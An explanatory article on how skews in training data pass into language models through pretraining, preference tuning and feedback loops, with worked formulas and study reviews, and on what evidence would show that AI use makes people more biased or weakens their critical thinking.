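# How biased training data shapes AI models, and what using them does to people's biases and critical thinking

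## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them to write, look things up and make decisions. Because people wrote most of the text these models learn from, it contains their prejudices and blind spots as well as their knowledge. A common worry is that AI trained on biased data gives biased answers, and that people who rely on it become more biased and stop thinking for themselves.

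Part of this worry has reached official documents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, write that early evidence suggests that reliance on AI tools "can weaken critical thinking skills". The 2025 edition had also covered bias, which the 2026 edition dropped when its scope narrowed to newer risks. The worry as people usually put it runs together four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

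1. Skews in the training data pass into the model, which sometimes strengthens them.
2. People who use a biased model become more biased themselves.
3. Using AI weakens people's critical thinking.
4. What models and their users write ends up in later training data, and the process repeats.

An invented example shows how they differ. Ruth manages a garden centre and starts using a chat assistant to draft references for seasonal workers. In the old references the model was trained on, the word "leader" appears in 30% of letters about men and 20% of letters about women with the same work record. If the assistant's drafts show the same gap, the model has learned the skew in its training data.

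Suppose that after a year of reading such drafts Ruth starts to see her male workers as supervisor material and passes over women who are just as good. If the drafts caused the change, a biased model has made her more biased. Ruth also used to go through the season's notes and ask what each worker had done. If a year of drafts has left her worse at doing that on her own, her critical thinking has weakened. Finally, some of her letters end up on the web, a developer trains the next model on them, and that model picks up the same skew.

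### How a language model learns, and where people come in

Developers start by collecting text, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and, as Bengio and colleagues describe, often try to improve the balance of topics and sources. They then pretrain the model, which is the first and longest stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every possible next fragment of a word). The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability next time, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. If "leader" follows "he" more often than it follows "she" in the text, a model that predicts the text well will reflect that, even if nobody tells it that men lead and women help.

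A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. They first train it on example answers. In preference tuning, raters then compare answers to the same request, and developers train the model to favour the kind they prefer. Other models now produce some of the example answers and comparisons. This synthetic data saves labour, but the new model may also learn the older model's skews from it.

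Human choices enter at each of these points, starting with whose writing goes in. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how training shapes model behaviour, reports that English often makes up at least 90% of the training data that developers have released or described. People also choose the labels. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that the gender and race labels in image datasets mostly record what an annotator perceived, since the people in the pictures seldom supplied them. Less obviously, raters can introduce bias without meaning any harm. If they tend to pick the warmer of two drafts of a reference for a woman, preference tuning will push women's references towards warmth, even if the original text was balanced.

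Biderman and colleagues conclude that each training stage could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias, and that researchers lack studies that trace imbalances in the data through every stage to biases in the finished model. Such studies are harder to do because developers usually disclose little about their training data. Outsiders can measure what a commercial model produces but often cannot compare it with the data the model learned from.

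### Three meanings of bias

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) complained that people who argue about biased algorithms often mean different things by the word "bias". They define it neutrally, as deviation from a standard of any kind. The philosopher Thomas Kelly holds a similar view, according to a review of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A biased coin departs systematically from what a fair coin would do, and a biased referee departs from impartiality. On either account, the claim that a model is biased is incomplete unless it specifies the standard from which the model deviates.

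Sometimes bias is a statistical error, measured against the truth about a population. In an example from Dehdashtian and colleagues, an opinion survey reaches people only through their workplaces and so misses the unemployed, which can happen without anyone involved being prejudiced.

Social stereotypes are usually judged against a standard of equal treatment. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a definition that includes a moral judgement, in which biased systems "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against people. A model can meet the statistical standard and still fail this one. Suppose 70% of garden-centre supervisors are men. A model that estimates the share at 70% is accurate, but if it uses that figure to decide which of two equally good workers to call a leader, it treats them unequally.

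A cognitive bias is a systematic error in how a person reasons. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists anchoring (sticking too close to the first figure or suggestion) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). A closely related error, belief bias, is judging an argument by whether one believes its conclusion rather than by whether the conclusion follows. For example, "All good supervisors are confident; Tom is confident; so Tom is a good supervisor" is a bad argument by the standard of logic, but Ruth may accept it if she already thinks highly of Tom.

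The popular worry mixes these meanings. If Ruth picks up an association between men and leadership from the assistant's drafts, she has acquired a stereotype, but she may still reason as well as before. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, is a cognitive bias that could carry the stereotype from the model to her, but this is a hypothesis that researchers have to test.

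The common phrase that models "inherit or amplify" bias is also ambiguous, because the two verbs describe different findings. In Ruth's example, "leader" appears in 30% of the training letters about men and 20% of those about women, a gap of 10 percentage points. A model whose drafts show the same gap has inherited the bias. A model that writes "leader" in 40% of letters about men and 10% of letters about women has amplified it, to 30 points. A model that writes it in 25% of both has removed it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher must measure the data and the model in the same way and against the same reference. Someone who looks only at the drafts can establish that the model is biased, but not whether it inherited or amplified the bias.

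The remedy depends on whether models only inherit bias from their training data. If they did, developers would only need to fix the data. But Biderman and colleagues note that for image generators, it is not enough to match the share of women in the training data to the share one wants in the pictures.

### Thinking less, and being less able to think

Definitions of critical thinking are as contested as definitions of bias, but the disagreement causes fewer problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking*, the philosopher Robert Ennis collected 17 definitions and argued that they are all versions of one concept, which the entry sums up as careful thinking directed to a goal. For claims about AI, the useful part of this concept is deliberately analyzing and evaluating a claim before accepting it. The philosopher John Dewey's example of the opposite was accepting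 the first idea that comes to mind. The entry also excludes routinely applying an algorithm to get an answer, so when Ruth lets a spreadsheet add up someone's work hours, she saves effort without handing over any critical thinking.

She does hand over part of a mental task, which is called cognitive offloading. People offload to other people as well as to tools. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) gives the everyday examples of writing something down or setting a reminder. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, stresses that offloading is often sensible, but that it is dangerous to offload the practice through which people build a skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. It treats as open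 whether generative AI will follow that pattern, which seems right because a calculator takes over the arithmetic, while a chat assistant can also decide what to calculate.

Suppose that Ruth now spends two minutes on a reference instead of twenty. She is thinking less about the reference, which may do harm if she signs a draft with a mistake she could have caught (researchers call this overreliance). It may do no harm if the draft is good and she spends the saved time on something harder. To show that AI had eroded her critical thinking, someone would have to take the assistant away, give her a pile of notes and find that she now weighs them worse than she would have if she had never used it. We can't tell from her two-minute references whether the skill has weakened or is intact but unused.

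Education researchers describe the same problem as the difference between performance and learning. Performance is what a student does during the task, with whatever help is available, while learning is what the student keeps and can use elsewhere. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticise a pooled analysis of 69 studies for reporting academic performance when it set out to measure student learning with AI. They ask for retention tests, given after a delay, and transfer tests, which use new problems. Neither good work nor low effort on a task done with AI proves a lasting gain or loss in what a person can do.

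Erosion is hard to establish for two reasons. The first is that people can only lose a skill they had. Riva and colleagues distinguish deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already has, from never-skilling, where a beginner never acquires it. Ruth has written references for twenty years, so a tester could compare her with her earlier self. Her nineteen-year-old deputy has never written one without AI, so the only useful comparison for him is with similar beginners who learned without it.

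The other complication is willingness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a critical thinker's abilities from their dispositions, meaning the inclination to use those abilities when needed. A year with the assistant might leave Ruth able to weigh the notes but no longer inclined to. In practice that could be just as bad as losing the ability, and a single test score will not distinguish the two. A tester might tell them apart by offering a reward for careful work and seeing whether the gap closes. Studies of lasting habits are even scarcer. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) observes that earlier work has mostly looked at offloading within single episodes.

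### A biased assistant and a weakened thinker are separate problems

The claim about people's biases and the claim about their thinking can each be true without the other, though they are easily merged into one account in which people stop thinking and so absorb the model's bias.

Even if Ruth's assistant always wrote fair references, she might still lose the habit of weighing the notes. She might lose it faster, because she would never catch a mistake that made her careful again. Riva and colleagues mention a mathematical model in which accurate AI recommendations reduce people's effort to learn so much that shared knowledge erodes. They call this a theoretical possibility, which nobody has observed in an organisation.

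Suppose Ruth uses the biased assistant and checks every draft against her notes. Every statement is true. Tom did organise the spring delivery, and Anna was kind to customers. But the draft about Anna omits that she organised the autumn delivery. Ruth would have to think about what is missing, or compare a hundred letters, to see that the assistant picks out leadership for men and kindness for women. Reading each letter carefully on its own gives her little protection, because the assistant has already chosen which facts to include.

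To link the two claims, researchers would need an experiment that varies both whether an assistant has a planted bias and how much participants think, for example by requiring half of them to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. If the planted bias moves people much more when they have thought less, then reduced thinking is part of how the bias influences them. That experiment would cover only a single sitting. To test the long-run claim, that AI use erodes thinking and thereby leaves people open to later bias, researchers would need to randomly assign people to months with or without an assistant, then measure how easily a new, biased assistant sways them. A survey finding that heavy users are both less critical and more prejudiced would not settle the question, since a third factor such as age or education could produce both.

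### Which kind of study can test which claim

| Kind of study | What it can test | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory and simulation | Whether amplification, erosion or a feedback loop is possible, and under what conditions | Whether it happens |
| Training experiments, in which researchers alter the data and train a model on it | Whether a skew in the data causes a skew in the model | Whether the result carries over to larger commercial models |
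| Audits of datasets and released models | How far the data or the model departs from a named reference | Where the model's bias came from |
| Experiments that expose people to a planted bias | Whether a biased model shifts people's judgements | Whether assistants in ordinary use are that biased |
| Experiments with an unaided test, taken after AI is withdrawn | Whether a period with AI leaves people worse at a task | What years of use do |
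| Surveys and usage records | How people use AI, and how much thinking they report | What caused what |

Readers most often go wrong with the bottom row. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether AI use weakened people's thinking or whether people who think less critically turn to AI more. Even researchers fail to separate these two explanations. *Brainrot* (2026) describes one survey of more than 600 people as finding a negative impact of AI dependency on critical thinking, but Riva and colleagues point out that the survey's design does not establish a cause, and Bengio and colleagues note that its participants assessed themselves.

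Testing people without AI assistance is the most direct way to check the claim about erosion, and researchers have begun to do this, as in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). But someone who does badly minutes after losing an assistant may be annoyed or still adjusting to working alone, so a test a week or a month later would be better evidence. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) judge that the early studies do not establish a decline that persists once the assistance is gone. They use a set of equations to model how human and machine abilities might change together, and they present irreversible decline as a hypothesis of that model.

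The feedback loop is the hardest of the four claims to test, because no single kind of study covers the whole loop. Researchers can train a series of models, each on the output of the last, and see whether a bias grows. If each model passes on only part of the bias, it shrinks with every round. Biderman and colleagues list as an open question whether synthetic data compounds bias or only makes it harder to detect. To show that the loop operates outside the laboratory, researchers would also have to measure how much text like Ruth's letters gets into the next training corpus, and compare the resulting model with one trained without it.

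## Theory: why a model can be more skewed than its training data

No model reproduces its training data exactly, and some of the differences increase a skew already in the data. Researchers can show mathematically when this should happen if they first agree on how to measure the increase.

### Measuring amplification

Most later work starts from a measure that Zhao, Wang and colleagues applied in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) to models that label what people in photographs are doing. For each activity, the measure is a group's share of the people the model labels as doing it, minus the group's share in the training data. Women were about 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs and 84% of the people the model labelled as cooking, an amplification of 18 percentage points. The average amplification across all activities was 5 points. Fewer than half of the activities showed any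 amplification, and it was greater for strongly skewed activities than for mildly skewed ones.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that this measure can be negative even when a model has amplified a bias. To adapt one of their examples, suppose that 120 photographs show garden-centre staff, 90 men and 30 women, and that 30 of the men and 20 of the women are watering plants. Two thirds of the women are watering, compared with one third of the men, but men still make up 60% of the people watering because there are more of them. If a model labels every woman as watering and no man, it has exaggerated the association between women and watering. Yet the original measure comes out at minus 60 points, because men's share of the people labelled as watering drops from 60% to zero.

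Their replacement compares rates within each group and counts a change as positive if it strengthens the association already in the data. The model raises the women's rate from 67% to 100% and lowers the men's from 33% to 0%. Both changes widen the existing gap, so the measure gives an amplification of 33 points.

The new measure is "directional" because it separates two errors that the old one merged. A model may wrongly infer that a woman is watering because of her gender, or that a person is a woman because of a watering can. In one photograph collection, men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky traced this to the model's gender predictions, since it labelled too many people with keyboards as men but missed keyboards in pictures of men. The model also predicted "man" too often in general. When they adjusted its cut-off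 so that it predicted the right overall share of men, the average amplification on that collection, by the original measure, fell from 4 points to 0.1, so a badly placed cut-off accounted for nearly all of it, at least in this case.

The choice of reference can even reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky had a fill-in-the-blank language model choose pronouns for people in various occupations, then compared the same outputs with three references. The measured amplification was about 14 points against an equal split between "he" and "she", about 4 points against Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, and minus 13 points against US labour statistics. Only the Wikipedia figure bears on whether the model exaggerated the skew in its training data.

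### Always giving the most probable answer

In the simplest case, a model amplifies a skew in its training data even though it has learned the data correctly. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women in healthcare that don't show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. The training data contain two nurses for every doctor, so a model that learns this correctly gives each new picture a two-thirds chance of showing a nurse. If it always outputs the more probable label (top-choice prediction), it labels all the women nurses. If it instead draws each label at random according to the probabilities (sampling), it labels two thirds of them nurses, which matches the skew in the training data.

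Sampling reduces accuracy. Always answering "nurse" is right 67% of the time, while a sampled answer matches the truth (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 56%, of the time. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) call this kind of amplification unavoidable, in the sense that any change that removes it from a model with the best possible accuracy makes that model less accurate.

Models amplify bias less when each case contains clearer evidence of the right answer. If the photographs showed name badges, top-choice prediction would label the doctors correctly and amplify nothing. Leino and colleagues give a formula for an idealised case with two classes and bell-shaped measurements. When three quarters of cases belong to one class and the class averages are only half a standard deviation apart, the best classifier picks the larger class nearly every time. Real datasets followed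 the same pattern. A simple classifier raised the larger class's share from 78% to about 90% in a drug consumption dataset with weak cues, but by only 2 points in a breast cancer dataset with much clearer cues.

Top-choice prediction can also erase a gap between groups. Ruth's figures for the word "leader" are 30% for men and 20% for women. If the model made a single yes-or-no choice in each letter, "no" would be more probable for both groups, and the word would appear in none of the letters. With shares of 60% and 40%, it would appear in every letter about a man and in none about a woman. The gap widens this much when one group's share is above 50% and the other's is below, so a small skew in the data can produce a larger gap in the output than a large skew does.

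Chat assistants usually sample, but often from a sharpened version of their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the sharpening. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from its probabilities as they are, and as the temperature falls towards zero, it gets closer to always giving its top choice. At 0.6, the nurses' two thirds would become 76%. Even a model that samples may behave as if it always gave its top choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to choose evenly among options, they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. The paper traces this to post-training, which had made the models' internal probabilities extremely lopsided. Conversely, Taori and Hashimoto point to earlier work in which image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly behaved much like samplers, although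 they always output their top choice.

Leino and colleagues also found a form of amplification that arises even when the classes are the same size. For example, a model might learn to tell references for supervisors from references for other staff, using equal numbers of each. A mention of managing people points strongly towards "supervisor", and a mention of seasonal work points strongly away. Dozens of weak cues, such as a long letter or the word "reliable", point slightly towards "supervisor", so each should get a small weight. But gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step, tends to give weak cues too much weight when there are few training examples. Because nearly all the weak cues point towards "supervisor", the errors add up, and the model labels too many people as supervisors.

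In simulations with one strong cue for each class, this bias grew as the researchers added weak cues for one class and shrank as they added training examples. A model with the ideal weights would not have shown it. So, unlike the nurse problem, feature-wise amplification can in principle be removed without losing accuracy. It is unclear how much it matters for a language model trained on trillions of words, though even that much text may contain few examples of a particular group in a particular role.

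### How preference tuning magnifies a majority

Preference tuning can turn a narrow majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proved this for the ideal outcome of the two main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF fits a scoring system to the raters' choices and then trains the model to score well. DPO skips the separate scoring system but has the same ideal outcome.

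The proof is short enough to follow for two competing answers, y and y′, where a share p of raters prefers y. Developers first look for a score, or reward, r for each answer. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers y depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Writing exp(x) for the number e raised to the power x:

p = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]

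Dividing p by 1 − p cancels the denominators:

exp(r(y) − r(y′)) = p / (1 − p)

If 80% of raters prefer y, the right-hand side is 0.8/0.2 = 4. At this stage, the rewards match the raters' split without exaggerating it.

Developers then train the model to earn high rewards without straying too far from the reference model, which is the version they had before preference tuning. Let π(y) be the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it. Training aims to maximise

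average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's answers, and it is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same. The number β sets how heavily the training penalises this divergence.

At the best trade-off, shifting a little more probability from y′ to y gains exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

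r(y) − r(y′) = β · [ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − ln(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))]

Dividing by β, taking exp of both sides and inserting p/(1 − p) from the first step gives

π(y)/π(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

This is the result of Slocum and colleagues for two answers, which they write as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·p^(1/β). The tuned model takes the reference model's odds and multiplies them by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power lies between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the ideal tuned model gives the majority's answer this often:

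| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

Suppose that 55% of raters prefer the warmer of two drafts of Ruth's letters when the letter is about a woman, and 45% when it is about a man. With β = 0.1, the tuned model picks the warm draft for 88% of women and 12% of men, so a 10-point gap among the raters becomes a 76-point gap in the letters. But if 80% of raters preferred warmth for women and 70% for men, the model would write warm letters for nearly everyone, and the gap would almost disappear. As with top-choice prediction, the result depends on whether the majority preference flips between the groups.

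Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the sharpening. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, because one number controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the reference model. Their proposed remedy, soft preference learning, controls the two separately. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the sharpening to maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The formula supports the second view, since a heavier penalty means a larger β and less sharpening. However, developers can't just set β to 1, because the model would then stay close to the reference model and learn less of what raters want.

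Sharpening is sometimes useful. If raters disagree because some clicked carelessly, following the majority removes mistakes. In a preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this was noise. But the training treats a careless click and a considered minority view the same way.

### A taste for the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer familiar-sounding text to less familiar text of equal quality. The paper models the reward as the answer's true quality plus α · ln π_ref(y), where α is the strength of the bias and π_ref(y), the answer's probability under the reference model, stands in for familiarity.

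The same algebra as before then gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality of y / β)

When two answers are equally good, the last factor cancels, and the tuned model exaggerates any difference in how often the reference model gives each one. Suppose the reference model makes the surgeon in a story a man 67% of the time, and raters like the stories equally well apart from their taste for the familiar. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the share of male surgeons rises to 80%. If α is five times β, the exponent is 6 and the share rises to 98%.

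To check for this bias, *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that had received the same rating for correctness. Raters gave higher helpfulness ratings to the answers to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability. The paper estimates α at 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another. These figures should not be used in the formula with β = 0.1, because they are based on helpfulness ratings and average probabilities per word fragment, which are not in the same units as the rewards in training. They are good evidence that α is above zero, but weaker evidence of how much sharpening it causes. Differences in clarity between equally correct answers might also explain part of the preference.

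### How far real training follows the formulas

The derivation assumes that developers have unlimited comparisons, that the rewards fit them perfectly and that training reaches the best possible trade-off. Actual training may stop well short of that trade-off. Many prominent projects also simplify the data before training by taking a majority vote on each pair of answers and discarding the split, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A 55% majority then looks the same as a unanimous one, so the minority's preference is lost before β has any effect.

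With more than two answers, the claim that preference tuning favours the majority also assumes that a single set of scores can reproduce everyone's choices. Suppose 55% of raters rank three drafts A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A, so that most raters put A first. Halpern and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry rewards rank answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. Draft A wins 55% of its comparisons. Draft B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%, so B gets the highest reward. In such cases tuning magnifies a compromise that few people object to, which may be bland, rather than the majority's favourite.

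Researchers can partly check this theory on models whose developers publish every training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through post-training and measured how much its answers to the same request differed in meaning. In the version that reasons before answering, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) removed 62% of the pretrained model's variety, and DPO, a form of preference tuning, removed another 4%. In the version that answers directly, the losses were 38% and 23%. Each version kept more than a third of the original variety, so neither came close to always giving one answer. Most of the narrowing came before preference tuning, and the researchers connect it to narrow example data, since two other models had written all the examples for the reasoning version.

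A model can lose variety without becoming more biased if the answers it stops giving are wrong, as some of Olmo 3's were. On one programming test, the drop in variety among correct answers was only 38% as large as the drop among all answers. But variety fell by 78% on a set of questions about contested values, where the lost answers are more likely to be legitimate views.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's answers less varied, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers match. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models tested gave survey answers that matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After training on roughly 3,000 or more human answers, all four models came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.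 Training on fewer answers sometimes moved a model further from the human level. On programming problems, two of the models initially gave more varied answers than people did, and training reduced that variety.

Their proof shows that enough data helps because the closer a model's probabilities come to the population's, the less the two can differ in variety. But a model can match the population's variety and still have the wrong probabilities. For example, a model that gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% is exactly as varied as a population that splits the other way round.

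### Training on a model's own outputs

Taori and Hashimoto worked out when the feedback loop from one model to the next stays under control. In their setting, each round adds m new examples that people have labelled and k examples that the latest model has labelled, and developers retrain on everything collected so far. They track a single measure of bias, such as the share of healthcare workers labelled as nurses. The symbol δ is the most by which a newly trained model's bias differs, on average, from the bias of the data it learned from. They prove that, however many rounds pass, the model's bias differs from that of the original human data by at most

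((m + k)/m) · δ

The fraction comes from errors accumulating as each model labels data for the next. The first model adds an error of up to δ. In the long run, model-labelled examples make up a share s = k/(m + k) of the data. The next model therefore learns from data that contain up to s·δ of that error, and adds up to δ of its own. The maximum total approaches δ · (1 + s + s² + …), which equals δ/(1 − s), the same as the bound.

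If δ = 0.02, each model departs from its data by at most 2 points. When models label 10% of the new examples, the limit is (100/90) · 0.02 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points, which is only slightly more than the maximum error of a single round. When they label 90%, it is (100/10) · 0.02 = 0.2, or 20 points. If people stop contributing, m is zero and the formula no longer gives a limit.

The safety of the loop therefore depends on how the model chooses answers. A model that samples accurately has a small δ, but for the top-choice model in the nurse example, δ is already 33 points in the first round. If that model labels half of all new photographs, the share labelled "nurse" in the data climbs from 67% towards 83%, because half of the new labels follow the true ratio and the other half are all "nurse".

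The actual drift may be much smaller than this upper bound. The bound also rests on two assumptions that matter for Ruth. First, the mix of cases stays the same, so the model affects how people label photographs but not which photographs they take. Second, people who work without the model keep producing the same kind of data as before. If reading biased drafts changes how Ruth writes her own letters, the examples written without the model change too, and the bound is no longer guaranteed.

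According to the theory summarised in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), variety eventually vanishes if each generation of models trains only on the previous generation's output. Training is far more stable if developers keep the human data and add synthetic data to it. When they replace the human data, even accurate sampling can't prevent the loss, and rare views and groups disappear first. For example, if a view appears in 1% of texts, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of missing it completely. If it does, no later model in the chain can learn that view again.

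To predict the amplification in a commercial assistant, outsiders would need to know its β, how raters split on each kind of request, how the product samples its answers and how much of the training text came from models. Developers seldom disclose these details in full. The effects can also compound or cancel. If tuning has raised a 55% majority to 88%, a product that gives only the model's top choice raises it to 100%. But raters who reward even-handed letters could undo a skew that the model picked up in pretraining. The formulas don't determine which of these happens in a deployed system, or how large the result is.

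## Training experiments: how a skew in the data reaches the model

The formulas give conditions under which a model should exaggerate a skew in its data. To see what happens in practice, researchers alter the training data or follow a model through its training, and measure how the bias changes.

### Planted skews in image classifiers

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, introduced a skew into collections of small photographs. They randomly divided the kinds of object in the photographs into two classes for a network to learn to tell apart, then turned some of the photographs into negatives. In one set-up, they did this to 80% of the photographs in the first class and 20% of those in the second. A negative therefore probably belonged to the first class, although nothing about the object itself made its picture a negative. The negatives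 stand in for a social group whose members mostly hold one kind of job.

By Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure, the networks consistently exaggerated a partial skew. They didn't when the data had no skew, or when the skew was total and left nothing to exaggerate. The smallest and largest networks amplified the skew more than medium-sized ones did. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on whichever clue is easiest to learn, here the negative, while a large one can learn both clues and uses the negative to make its predictions more confident. Among the larger networks, amplification rose with overconfidence (being right less often than the stated confidence implies), but the overall link was weak.

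Amplification depended most on whether the group was easier to recognise than the class. Networks amplified the skew most strongly early in training, when they could already spot a negative but not yet an object. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the network had to identify negatives and the kind of object became the irrelevant group, the early predictions were less skewed than the data. The researchers also blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group, and varied how visible each was. The network amplified the skew only when the group picture was more visible.

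A reference letter looks like the case that produces amplification, because "he" or "she" appears in nearly every sentence while the evidence of leadership is limited and indirect. This is only an analogy, because Hall and colleagues tested two-way choices about images, while a language model has to predict every word.

### How to score a stereotype

Most training studies of language models use benchmarks made of sentence pairs. One sentence expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it, as in "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". Researchers compute the probability that the model assigns to each sentence, adjust for length, and count the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher. The reference point is 50%, where stereotyped sentences score higher as often as their opposites. The two most common benchmarks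 are CrowS-Pairs, with 1,677 pairs in its revised English version, and StereoSet, with 2,106 in the version used here.

The 50% reference point on CrowS-Pairs, which is meant to indicate no bias, is less reliable than it looks. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a model before training, when its internal numbers were random and it had learned nothing about any group. It should have scored 50%, but it scored 46% overall, 57% on gender and only 21% on religion. An untrained model gives every word fragment roughly the same probability, so its score depends on how many fragments each sentence contains. By the end of pretraining, the religion score had risen to 43%, which still counts as favouring the opposite of the stereotype. A change in the score is therefore more informative than its distance from 50%.

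It is also unclear how well these scores predict what a model does in use. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, note that earlier studies found only a limited correlation between sentence-pair scores and bias in practical tasks. Yahia and colleagues also tried to measure bias in models' answers, using BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions. One question mentions a janitor and a scientist and asks who failed classes in high school, though the text doesn't say. But the smaller models tended to pick the same letter regardless of the question, even after post-training. BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, so a model that does this can score close to zero bias whatever it has learned. The findings that follow therefore come from sentence probabilities.

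### When the bias appears

Yahia and colleagues scored more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The model they followed most closely was OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion adjustable numbers. Its CrowS-Pairs score went from 46% to 58% in the first 40,000 training steps, about 2% of pretraining, then rose only to 60% over the remaining 1.87 million. Larger versions of OLMo 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion adjustable numbers, and an older open model called Pythia also picked up most of their bias early.

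The bias appeared while the model was learning basic language skills, such as predicting the last word of a story. Yahia and colleagues think the model learns both from which words tend to appear together. The bias and the skills would correlate whatever the cause, because both rise early and then level off, so the researchers also looked for the stereotypes in the training text itself.

For this they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words appear together than their separate frequencies would lead one to expect. Let c(u) and c(v) be the number of times that words u and v occur in a corpus of M words, and c(u, v) the number of times that u occurs with v among the 40 words on either side. Then

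PMI(u, v) = log₂ [c(u, v) · M / (c(u) · c(v))]

(In practice they add one to each count, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.)

Take an invented corpus of a million words in which "woman" occurs 1,000 times, "kind" 1,000 times and "leader" 500 times. Suppose "kind" appears near "woman" 160 times and "leader" appears near it 40 times. Then

PMI(woman, kind) = log₂ [160 · 1,000,000 / (1,000 · 1,000)] = log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3

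PMI(woman, leader) = log₂ [40 · 1,000,000 / (1,000 · 500)] = log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3

The difference is 1, and since the logarithm is to base 2, this means that "kind" is twice as strongly associated with "woman" as "leader" is. The raw counts differ by a factor of four, but half of that arises because "kind" is the more common word. (Both PMIs are high mainly because the window of 80 words catches many chance meetings. This affects both equally, so it drops out of the difference.)

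Yahia and colleagues computed this difference for each benchmark item from samples of each model's training text. They checked whether the model favoured the stereotype more strongly where the text did, after allowing for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no such relationship. From training step 2,000 onwards, the relationship was positive on both benchmarks in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and in OLMo 2 it largely remained after post-training.

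This is good evidence that the model's stereotypes follow those in its corpus. It doesn't settle whether the model inherits the bias or amplifies it, because PMI and sentence preferences are measured in different units. It is also a correlation, and a causal test requires changing the text and training again.

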